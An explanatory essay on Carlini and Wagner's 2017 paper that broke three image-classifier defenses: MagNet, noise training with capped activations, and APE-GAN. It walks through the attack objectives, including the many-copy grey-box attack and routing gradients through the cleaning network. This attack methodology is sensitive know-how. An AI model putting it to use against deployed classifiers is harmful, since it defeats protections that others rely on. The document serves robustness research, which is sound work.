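# Carlini and Wagner's 2017 note on breaking MagNet and two other defenses against adversarial examples

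## What the note is and what a reader needs to follow it

*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* is a short paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, on the security of image classifiers. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 22 November 2017. It concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Carlini and Wagner attacked three of the defenses that research groups had recently proposed for protecting neural networks against such inputs, and broke all three.

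The first defense was MagNet, which rejects images that look unnatural and tries to clean the rest before classifying them. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) had been presented about three weeks earlier at ACM CCS, a computer-security conference. The second came from *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017), which trained networks on noisy images and capped the signals that pass between layers. The third, APE-GAN, does not appear in the note's title. Carlini and Wagner say they had not set out to attack it, but added it because it was very similar to MagNet. It also passes each image through a network meant to clean it.

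Carlini and Wagner ran the attacks on two standard image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 grey pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square. The attack on MagNet succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Attacks on the other two defenses succeeded 100% of the time on both collections. Earlier in 2017, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner had warned that MNIST seems to have somewhat different security properties from CIFAR-10, so a result on MNIST alone is weak evidence.

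### Adversarial examples and distortion

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took networks that recognized objects well and found that an imperceptible change to a test image could switch the network's answer. They searched for this change by optimization, adjusting the image to make the network's error as large as possible, rather than by adding random noise. The result surprised them because a network that classifies new images well should also correctly classify an old image that has been slightly altered.

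A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, called a logit, and $Z(x)_i$ denotes the logit of class $i$ for image $x$. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit is also the most probable, and the classifier gives that class as its answer.

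In a targeted attack, the attacker must make the classifier output a specific wrong class, which is harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner used targeted attacks throughout the note and chose each target at random from the wrong classes. Meng and Chen, who designed MagNet, had tested it on untargeted attacks, reasoning that those are harder to defend against. The note's success rates are therefore for a harder task than the one attackers faced in Meng and Chen's tests.

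A success rate means little unless the reader also knows how much the attacker changed the images. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a 7 into a 9, and getting the classifier to read it as a 9 doesn't show a flaw in the classifier. So the note also gives the average distortion, or size of the change, measured by L2 distance. This is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel.

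$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1.0. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each also gives 1.0, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. So does changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by about 0.036, which is much harder to see.

For comparison, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, needed an average distortion of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10 to push undefended networks to a randomly chosen wrong class. Spread evenly over the image, 1.76 would be about 6% of the brightness range at every pixel of a digit. The CIFAR-10 figure would come to about 0.6%, or one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. (Real adversarial changes are uneven, so these are only for scale.)

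L2 distance only roughly measures how different two images look to people. Other researchers count the altered pixels or take the largest change to any one of them, and Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. A defense can still be judged mainly by comparing distances. If the smallest change that fools a defended network is hardly bigger than the smallest change that fools an undefended one, the defense adds very little protection.

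### The Carlini-Wagner attack

All three attacks in the note build on the L2 method from the 2016 paper. The attacker has an image $x$ and a target class $t$, and wants the nearest image $x'$ that the classifier puts in class $t$. Stated like that, the problem is awkward for a computer to solve, because "the answer is $t$" is either true or false and gives no hint about which way to move. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a loss, a number that falls as the image gets closer to the target class. The attack then minimizes a sum:

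$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(x')$$

$$\ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;0\Big)$$

The first term is the squared distortion, and the second is the loss $\ell$ multiplied by a constant $c$. The loss is the highest logit among the classes other than the target, minus the target's logit, or zero if that difference is negative.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a picture of a 7 gets logits of 6.0 for "7", 2.5 for "1" and 4.0 for "9", and the attacker wants "9". The strongest competitor is "7", which leads by 2.0, so the loss is 2.0. A small change to the picture then moves the three logits to 4.9, 2.4 and 5.0. The difference is now −0.1, so the loss is zero and the classifier outputs "9". The second term now contributes nothing, so the attacker can lower the sum only by moving the picture back towards the original while keeping it classified as "9".

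The search uses gradient descent. At each step the computer works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the sum, then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it. In the 2016 experiments Carlini and Wagner took 10,000 such steps for every value of $c$ they tried. Working out these effects directly means tracing the calculation back through the network, which requires the network's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and much of the argument over defenses is about this requirement.

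The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the distortion term dominates, and the image barely changes and keeps its correct label. If it is too large, the target-class term dominates, and the search changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did, but with distortion that grew as $c$ increased. The attacker finds roughly the smallest value that works by binary search, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure.

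Using logits in the loss also matters. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. With some of the losses computed from probabilities, the gradient is tiny near the original image and becomes far larger on the way to the target. In one case they measured an average of about $2^{-20}$ at the start and $2^{-1}$ at the end, and no single value of $c$ suits both. An attacker who uses such a loss may conclude that a network is robust when the search has only stalled.

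Testing a network with only a weak attack can be misleading. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is older than Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and needs much less computation. It takes one step, moving every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction helps the attack. When Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with random targets on undefended networks, it succeeded 42% of the time on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10, while their L2 attack succeeded every time. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that an undefended network stops about half of the attacks.

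An adversarial example at distance 2 proves that the network can be fooled at that distance, but a failed attack leaves open whether another attack would succeed. Ruling out every nearby adversarial example takes a mathematical proof, which, as Carlini and Wagner noted, is sound but much harder to carry out in practice.

### Transferability

An attacker can still attack a network whose parameters he cannot see. Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change computed to fool one network can also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, a property called transferability. The attacker trains his own network, makes adversarial examples using full knowledge of its parameters, and submits them to the target network.

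An adversarial image made for one network may not transfer to another. The basic attack stops as soon as the target class draws level, so its images lie at the decision boundary of the attacker's own network, and a second network's boundary may be slightly different. To move the images further past the boundary, the attacker replaces the 0 in the loss above with $-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is called the confidence. With $\kappa=1$, the loss in the invented example would be −0.1 at the second set of logits and could fall as far as −1, so the search would continue until "9" led by a full point. This larger lead requires more distortion.

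Carlini and Wagner measured the effect in 2016 with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. As they increased $\kappa$ from 0, the share of examples that carried over from one network to the other rose steadily, then levelled off near 100% when $\kappa$ reached about 20. Another method, which the note credits to earlier work, is to build each example to fool several of the attacker's own networks at once before trying it on the real target.

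It is less clear why transfer happens. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites several papers that found that different models learn overlapping decision boundaries, and it describes the deeper reasons as a subject of ongoing research. Because of transfer, keeping a model's parameters secret makes an attack harder but may not prevent it.

### What the attacker knows

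A claim that a defense works is incomplete without a description of the attacker. For defenses like MagNet, which are added to an existing classifier, it is useful to distinguish attackers by how much they know about the defense. In each case, the attacker knows the classifier completely.

An oblivious attacker does not know that there is a defense, and so builds adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and sends them in. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the word in this sense. A grey-box attacker knows which defense is in place and how its designers built and trained it, but lacks its parameters. This attacker can train a copy, attack the copy and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the original. A white-box attacker also has the parameters, and can run gradient descent through the classifier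 and the defense together. Only grey-box and white-box attackers can mount an adaptive attack, which they design against a particular defense after it is fully specified.

The same defense can work well against the first attacker and fail against the last. Oblivious examples often sit just past the point where the undefended classifier changes its answer. Almost any processing of the image shifts that point a little, so many of the examples stop working. But the defended classifier has its own points where the answer changes, and an attacker who can compute gradients through the whole system will look for those instead. Meng and Chen made this argument themselves, and their measurements support it. On CIFAR-10, MagNet correctly handled 93.7% of oblivious examples from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. When they switched off its detectors and aimed the attack at the network that cleaned the images,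 accuracy fell to about zero.

NIST studies white-box attacks because they expose the worst case, though it concedes that they rest on very strong assumptions and calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. Few real attackers know as much as a white-box attacker, which is a reasonable objection to testing against one. The oblivious test has a different weakness, which is that its attacker knows too little. Carlini and Wagner wrote in their earlier 2017 paper that any defense should pass this test trivially and that one which fails it will fail the harder tests too, so passing it rules out very little.

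The original papers use the labels inconsistently. Meng and Chen call an attacker "black-box" if he lacks the defense's parameters, and their tests under that heading use oblivious attacks. Guo, Rana and colleagues call that same oblivious attacker "gray-box" in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which appeared at about the same time as the note. Carlini and Wagner changed their own usage within the year.

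| Attacker | Knowledge of the defense | Names in the papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious | None | "Black-box" in Meng and Chen; "gray-box" in Guo and colleagues; "zero-knowledge" in Carlini and Wagner's detection paper |
| Grey-box | Design and training, without the parameters | "Graybox" in Meng and Chen; "limited-knowledge" or "black-box" in Carlini and Wagner's detection paper |
| White-box | Everything | "Whitebox" in Meng and Chen; "perfect-knowledge" in Carlini and Wagner's detection paper |

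Some uses of "black-box" do not fit the table because they concern the classifier, not an added defense. Zantedeschi and colleagues use it for attacks that make the examples on a similar or substitute model, without inside information about the real one. NIST uses it for an attacker who has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. "Robust to black-box attacks" can therefore describe quite different results, and a reader can tell which is meant only by checking what the attacker in the experiment knew and could access.

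For each of the three defenses, whatever its label, Carlini and Wagner ask whether its designers tested it against someone trying to defeat that particular defense.

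## Attacking a defense whose parameters are secret: MagNet

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. A random grid of 784 brightness values, for example, almost always looks like static rather than a digit. Researchers think natural images lie in a small region, which they call the data manifold. A classifier trains only on images from this region, so its answers elsewhere are unreliable. Meng and Chen designed MagNet on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. MagNet tries to reject the ones far from the manifold and move the closer ones back onto it.

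Both jobs use autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce their input. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on normal images, so that the defense would not depend on knowing any particular attack. They expected such a network to copy normal images well and unnatural ones badly, and the bad copies to look more normal than the inputs.

### How MagNet processes an image

An incoming image $x$ goes to one or more detectors first. The simpler kind runs the image through an autoencoder $AE$ and measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the image and its copy:

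$$E(x)=\|x-AE(x)\|_p$$

With $p=2$ this is the Euclidean distance, and with $p=1$ it is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences at each pixel. The detector rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more adversarial examples but also rejects more normal images, so Meng and Chen set the threshold according to how many false alarms they could accept. On MNIST they used two of these detectors, one for each distance, and let each reject at most 0.1% of normal images.

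A small adversarial change can leave the reconstruction error low, so for CIFAR-10 Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for the image and for its copy. A normal image and its copy should get nearly the same probabilities, but copying an adversarial image tends to disturb the attacker's change and so shift the probabilities. The detectors measure this shift by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

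The softmax function can hide such a shift. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a two-class classifier gives an image logits of 20 and 5, and gives the copy 12 and 5. The gap between the logits falls from 15 to 7, but the favoured class has a probability above 99.9% both times. Dividing the logits by a constant, the "temperature", before applying softmax solves this. At a temperature of 10, the two probabilities become 82% and 67%. On CIFAR-10, MagNet had two such detectors, at temperatures of 10 and 40, and a third that measured reconstruction error.

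If every detector accepts the image, a reformer replaces it with an autoencoder's copy, and the classifier labels the copy. The classifier needs no retraining. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on normal images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST, and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

### The designers' tests

Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as correctly handled if MagNet either rejected it or classified it correctly. By this measure, accuracy was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10 against examples from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack that were made without taking MagNet into account. When they raised the attack's confidence, the reformer repaired fewer examples, but the detectors caught more because the examples lay further from the manifold. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dipped at medium confidence, where neither part was most effective, but stayed above 80%.

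Meng and Chen (2017) conceded that MagNet fails against a white-box attacker. The slides for their conference talk, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, include the heading "Whitebox defense is not practical".

To defend against the grey-box attacker, Meng and Chen borrowed an idea from cryptography. A good cipher stays secure even if the enemy knows how it works, provided the key is secret and there are too many keys to try. They proposed training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each session, or even each image, with the choice serving as the key. An attacker who couldn't predict the choice would need an image that fools every autoencoder in the collection, and Meng and Chen expected this to get harder as the collection grew larger and more diverse.

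Training the same network twice from different random starting values already gives two sets of parameters. To push the networks further apart, Meng and Chen trained $n$ autoencoders together on this loss, where MSE is the mean squared error between two images:

$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,AE_i(x)\big)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(AE_i(x),\tfrac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}AE_j(x)\Big)$$

The loss rises when an autoencoder reconstructs its input poorly and falls when its output differs from the average output of all the autoencoders. A larger $\alpha$ makes the autoencoders more diverse but their reconstructions less accurate. Here $\alpha$ is set to 0.2.

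They tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders. The published Carlini-Wagner attack handles only one network, so they removed the detectors and kept the reformer. They set the attack's confidence to 0 because they considered high-confidence examples an unfair test without the detectors that normally catch them. They generated adversarial examples on each autoencoder separately and tested each set against all eight.

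When attacker and defender used the same autoencoder, accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1%. When they used different ones, it was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When the defender picked at random, it was about 81%, and this last figure follows from the other two. The defender picks the attacker's autoencoder one time in eight and a different one otherwise:

$$\tfrac18\times 0\%+\tfrac78\times 92.5\%\approx 81\%$$

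With 16 autoencoders the same calculation gives 87%, and with a very large number it approaches 92.5%, the rate at which examples fail to transfer between autoencoders. All of the protection therefore comes from this failure to transfer. If the examples did transfer, accuracy would be close to zero however many autoencoders there were.

The test made transfer unlikely, because the attack only had to fool one autoencoder and, at confidence 0, stopped as soon as it succeeded. Meng and Chen had written that a grey-box attacker would have to fool the whole collection, but they did not test an attack that tried to.

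### An attack built on 32 autoencoders

A grey-box attacker can train copies of the defense, so Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders for the attacker, separate from the 16 that the defender would use. They then searched for one image that would get past all the attacker's copies, and tested it on the defender's MagNet.

The attack minimizes the basic sum of distortion and loss with one more term added, and each loss now runs over all the copies:

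$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell_c(x')+d\cdot\ell_d(x')$$

$$\ell_c(x')=\sum_j\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(R_j(x'))_i-Z(R_j(x'))_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

$$\ell_d(x')=\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\;0\big)$$

Here $R_j(x')$ is the image after processing by the attacker's $j$th reformer, so the classifier loss $\ell_c$ depends on the classifier's output for the reformed image. $D_j(x')$ is detector $j$'s score for the image, and $\tau_j$ is the threshold above which that detector rejects it. The attacker finds the weights $c$ and $d$ together by binary search.

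This example of one step uses three autoencoders instead of 32, a picture of a 7 that the attacker wants classified as a 9, and $\kappa=1$. All the numbers in the example are invented, and every detector has a threshold of 0.035.

| Autoencoder | Best rival's logit minus that of "9", before → after | Share of classifier loss, before → after | Detector score, before → after | Share of detector loss, before → after |
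| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.030 → 0.031 | 0 → 0 |
| B | −0.3 → −0.6 | −0.3 → −0.6 | 0.042 → 0.038 | 0.007 → 0.003 |
| C | −1.5 → −1.2 | −1 → −1 | 0.025 → 0.027 | 0 → 0 |
| Total | | −0.5 → −1.4 | | 0.007 → 0.003 |

Before the step, the image fools the classifier through B and C but not through A, and B's detector would reject it. "9" already leads by more than the required margin through C, so C doesn't influence the step, and the search can give up some of that lead to make progress on A and B. The scores of the detectors that accept the image can also rise a little without penalty. Suppose the step increases the squared distortion from 4.0 to 4.3, with $c=1$ and $d=10$. The whole sum still falls from 3.57 to 2.93, so the step is an improvement. A is still not fooled and B's detector would still reject the image, so the search continues. Carlini and Wagner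 ran 10,000 steps.

Using many copies matters most in principle, because a search against one autoencoder can exploit quirks of its particular parameters that another won't share. An image that works against 32 autoencoders has to rely mostly on properties they share. The defender's autoencoders come from the same training procedure, so they probably have those properties too.

The other settings allow for the remaining differences between the attacker's copies and the defender's networks. With $\kappa=1$, the score for "9" must lead by at least 1 through every copy, so a slightly different reformer can reduce the lead without reversing it. Carlini and Wagner also made the attacker's detectors stricter, setting their thresholds to reject 1% of normal images, against 0.1% for the real defender. An image that barely passes the copies should therefore pass the originals comfortably. This margin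 is clear on MNIST but less certain on CIFAR-10, where Meng and Chen had let the reconstruction detector reject 0.5% of normal images and each of the probability detectors 1%. If the defender in the CIFAR-10 attack used those settings, the margin was small for the reconstruction detector and absent for the other two.

### Results and their limits

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each collection.

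| Images | Classifier | Attack success | Mean L2 distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | With MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | With MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet thus forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Even so, a change of 0.45 spread evenly over a colour picture alters each value by about two brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner also printed a grid of MNIST digits pushed towards each wrong class. The only failure in the grid was a 7 that the defender's MagNet did not classify as a 6.

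These results are much worse for the defense than the 81% accuracy in Meng and Chen's grey-box test, even though Carlini and Wagner used targeted attacks and left the detectors in place. The attacker had the kind of knowledge that Meng and Chen's definition of grey-box allows.

The MNIST result is more reliable than the CIFAR-10 result because Carlini and Wagner used the MagNet designers' published code for MNIST and trained the models themselves. The code did not cover CIFAR-10, so they wrote their own version from the description in the MagNet paper. A faulty reimplementation could be easier to break than the original, and they do not report how theirs performed on normal images or against oblivious attacks.

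Carlini and Wagner also did not tune settings such as the number of autoencoders or the value of $\kappa$. This strengthens the case against MagNet, since a better-tuned attack should need smaller changes than 2.25 and 0.45. But readers can't tell from their figures how much each choice contributed, or whether five autoencoders would have done as well as 32.

### Why the secret did not work as a key

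With a good cipher, you learn nothing useful about messages encrypted under someone else's key by encrypting messages under your own. MagNet's autoencoders are not independent in this way, because they all train on the same images for the same purpose, and two perfect ones would produce identical copies of every normal image. The diversity term in the loss makes them differ more, but only to the extent that the defender tolerates less accurate copies.

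Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works and lacks only a small secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies this rule to defenses and says that a legitimate secret must be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. MagNet's random choice of autoencoder meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second hardly matters, because the attacker in 2017 didn't need to know which autoencoder the defender had picked and never tried to find out.

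Later defenders have tested for this. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) describes a defense that transforms each image using a private key. Its designers tried 100,000 random keys, took the ten most promising, and attacked models that used those keys. The resulting adversarial examples transferred poorly to the model with the real key. Like Meng and Chen, the designers tested their own defense, but they included an attacker who builds copies.

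Later evidence suggests that MagNet's weakness is common among defenses that clean images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made adversarial examples through one cleaning method and tried them on eight others, keeping the classifier the same. The examples succeeded between 58% and 96% of the time, even though the methods ranged from simple blurring to large generative models. They warn that switching at random among such methods may give no protection. The method used to make the examples still mattered, since examples made through a simple averaging filter fooled one of the stronger methods only 7% of the time.

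Secrecy can still help a defender slightly. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the attacker worked from undefended models, and by 17.2 points when the attacker worked from a defended one. An attacker therefore gains from knowing whether there is a defense. They calculate that hiding this raises the defender's accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and in many cases not at all.

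### What holds against each kind of attacker

MagNet's designers did not claim that it resists white-box attackers, and the grey-box result implies that it doesn't. A white-box attacker can do everything a grey-box attacker can, so he can succeed at least as often. He can also run the search on the defender's actual autoencoder instead of on 32 stand-ins, which should let him make smaller changes.

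MagNet's designers claimed that choosing randomly among diverse autoencoders would protect the classifier against a grey-box attacker. That claim fails on both image datasets, subject to the reservation about the CIFAR-10 code. MagNet still increases the distortion the attacker needs.

MagNet's best results were against oblivious attackers, but Lu and colleagues showed in 2018 that these results depended on which attack was used. They used the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on L1 distance to the Carlini-Wagner objective. After each gradient step, it restores every pixel that has changed by no more than a set amount $\beta$ and reduces all larger changes by $\beta$. This concentrates the changes on the pixels that matter most. Like Meng and Chen, they counted any wrong class as a success.

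About 90% of the examples got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The most successful MNIST setting had a mean L2 (Euclidean) distortion of 2.80, larger than the 2.25 that Carlini and Wagner needed for the harder task of making the classifier output a chosen class. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their own copies of MagNet, but it fits the expectation that an attacker who knows the defense can succeed with smaller changes.

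Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet, partly on suggestions from Meng. On MNIST, adding the probability detectors cut the attack's best success rate from 90% to 56%. Making the autoencoders much wider helped against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack but not against the elastic-net attack, whose best success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 80% to 94%.

The evidence that MagNet resists even ordinary oblivious attacks is weaker than it first appeared. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published performance with the models they trained. In their tests, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, at its most effective confidence setting, got 10% of its examples past MagNet on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen had reported less than 1% on MNIST and less than 20% on CIFAR-10.

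## Running a standard attack through the whole defense: noise training and APE-GAN

MagNet's designers let the defender keep the autoencoders' parameters secret, so Carlini and Wagner had to train copies of MagNet. The other two defenses' designers claimed protection against white-box attackers, so Carlini and Wagner could test those claims without training copies.

### Capped signals and noisy training images

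"Efficient Defenses" changes how the classifier is built and trained, and puts nothing in front of it. A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function. The usual one, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and lets positive totals through, however large. Zantedeschi and colleagues thought that a small change to an image could accumulate from layer to layer, so they capped the function at a value $t$, which they set to 1:

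$$f_t(x)=\min\big(\max(x,0),\,t\big)$$

They supported the cap with a bound. In an ordinary network, the output can move by at most the size of the image change times a constant that depends on the learned parameters. In the capped network, no unit can move by more than $t$, whatever the parameters are. This bound is correct, but it is the same for a tiny change as for a huge one, so it doesn't prevent a tiny change from pushing a unit all the way from 0 to 1.

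The second part of the defense adds Gaussian noise to the training data. For each training image, Zantedeschi and colleagues added ten noisy copies, shifting every pixel value by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. They used $\sigma=0.3$ on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The established alternative, adversarial training, trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They argued that it protects each image in only about one direction, while noise covers many directions and takes almost no computation to generate.

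Before any clipping to the valid brightness range, the noise moves an MNIST digit by a total L2 distance of about $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$. That distance is spread over 784 directions, so the noise typically moves the digit by only 0.3 along any one of them. An attacker puts the whole change into one chosen direction, so a network that has learned to ignore random noise of length 8 can still fail against a chosen change of length 2 or 3.

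Zantedeschi and colleagues claimed only that a successful attack would need changes large enough for a person to see, and they printed ten MNIST digits to illustrate this.

### What the designers tested

Zantedeschi and colleagues knew that a white-box test should attack the defended network, and remarked that other researchers had called attacks on the original network white-box. But their white-box tests used only FGSM and variants of it. In one variant, they increased the step size until the network's classification changed, then measured the change to the image relative to the image's L2 length. The average rose from 0.20 without a defense to 0.47 with the full defense. If FGSM found the nearest adversarial examples, the defense would have more than doubled their distance from the original images.

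They also used the much stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, but they ran it only on a different, undefended network and then transferred the images. On MNIST, the transferred attack was so weak that the undefended classifier still labelled 93.10% of the images correctly, which left little room for any defense to improve accuracy. The full defense raised this to 98.03%. On CIFAR-10, the defense slightly lowered accuracy, from 77.79% to 74.78%.

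Carlini and Wagner ran the attack directly on the defended network. They couldn't obtain the source code, so they rebuilt the defense from its description. Every attack succeeded, at these average distances:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Cap only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Noise and cap | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The full defense increased the distortion by 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. (The text of the note gives 30% for MNIST, which matches the noise-only row.) Nearly all of the increase comes from noise training. The cap adds 4% or 5% by itself and makes almost no difference when combined with noise training. Carlini and Wagner don't report how much results vary between training runs, so a difference as small as 0.56 versus 0.58 may be chance.

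These figures don't support the claim that attacks become visible. A distortion of 0.67, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about three of the 255 brightness steps, compared with two and a half for the undefended network. A poor reconstruction of the defense could have made it look weaker than it was, and Carlini and Wagner do not report its accuracy on normal images. Such an error is less likely here than with MagNet on CIFAR-10, though, because this defense consists of a new activation function and added noise.

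### APE-GAN and the attack its designers left out

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to turn an adversarial image back into the clean original, rather than to make an image from random numbers as generators usually do. Its loss weighted the squared pixel error by 0.7 and a term for fooling the discriminator by 0.3. Once trained, the generator cleans every image before the classifier labels it.

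Unlike MagNet's autoencoders, the generator was trained on adversarial examples. Shen and colleagues made these with FGSM, using a single attack strength for each dataset. On MNIST, they changed each pixel by 0.3. The classifier's error after cleaning was 2.8% at that strength but 21.0% at 0.4.

Shen and colleagues called resistance to white-box attacks the core of their work. They defined the attacker as having complete access to the "target model", by which they meant the classifier without the generator. They tested what this report calls an oblivious attack, building adversarial examples on that classifier, then cleaning them with the generator and measuring the error.

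Cleaning cut the error on Carlini-Wagner L2 examples from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier already got 20.2% of normal images wrong. Cleaning worked less well on examples that changed a few pixels by a lot, which the FGSM examples used in training did not do. For one such attack on MNIST, the error after cleaning was 38.6%.

Another reason the L2 examples were easy to clean is that Shen and colleagues set the attack's confidence to 0, which left the images right at the classifier's decision boundary. They also had to store the images as unrounded numbers, because rounding each brightness to one of 256 levels, as an ordinary image file does, seriously degraded them. A trained network should have little trouble cleaning examples that rounding can spoil.

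Shen and colleagues published their code and invited others to break the defense. Carlini and Wagner used that code and put the generator $G$ inside the attack's loss:

$$\ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(G(x'))_i-Z(G(x'))_t,\;0\Big)$$

The attacker now looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong even after the generator has cleaned it. Because the generator is a neural network, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the result by working backward through the classifier and then the generator. The attack succeeded every time. The average distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

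To explain the failure, Carlini and Wagner measured how far their adversarial examples were from the original images before and after cleaning. The average distance rose from 4.3 to 5.8. They concluded that the attack had caused the generator to make the images worse, and pointed to faint lines that became darker after cleaning.

The two distances are hard to reconcile with the rest of the note. The average distortions against APE-GAN were 2.17 and 0.72, and Carlini and Wagner do not say which images or settings gave 4.3. It can't be an average of squared distances on MNIST, because that average would be at least $2.17^2\approx4.7$. They also do not report how far the generator moves normal images. If it left the attacker's change alone and added an unrelated error of length 3.9, the total would also be 5.8, since $\sqrt{4.3^2+3.9^2}\approx5.8$. The figures suggest that the generator failed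 to undo the attack, but they are weaker evidence that it amplified the attack.

### Whether the attack was adaptive

Carlini and Wagner write that an existing attack defeats both defenses "without modification". This is accurate for noise training, where the defended system is a single network that can be attacked like any other. For APE-GAN, they acknowledge changing the loss, although they kept the same search procedure.

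The attack on APE-GAN is better described as adaptive, because the attacker needs the generator's parameters, and Shen and colleagues had already shown that most L2 examples made without the generator fail. But adapting the attack only meant replacing $Z(x')$ with $Z(G(x'))$. Shen and colleagues had the generator, the classifier and the attack code, so they could have run this test before publishing.

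### How to read the distortion figures

The attack has no limit on distortion, so a success rate of 100% is weak evidence against a defense. A success rate below 100% would mean that the search had got stuck or, in MagNet's case, that some examples had not transferred. The distances are more informative:

| Defense | Images | Undefended | Defended | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
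| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Noise and cap | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.58 | 26% |
| Noise and cap | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 20% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude, with some surprise, that all three defenses give about the same increase, roughly 30%. That is a fair average, since the mean of the six increases is 35% and the median is 32%, but they range from 6% to 67%, and both extremes are APE-GAN's. MagNet's figures also include the increase from having to fool 32 copies at once, which a white-box attacker would avoid. The table supports the conclusion that none of the defenses helps much, but it doesn't show that they all help by about the same amount.

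The undefended figures differ too. On CIFAR-10 they are 0.30, 0.56 and 0.43, although Carlini and Wagner used the same attack and the first 1,000 test images each time. They don't explain this, but each defense came from separate code, so each probably had a different classifier behind it. A defended figure is therefore comparable only with the undefended figure from the same experiment. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in the noise experiment was harder to fool (0.56) than the MagNet-defended network (0.45), so the choice of ordinary classifier apparently mattered more than any of the defenses.

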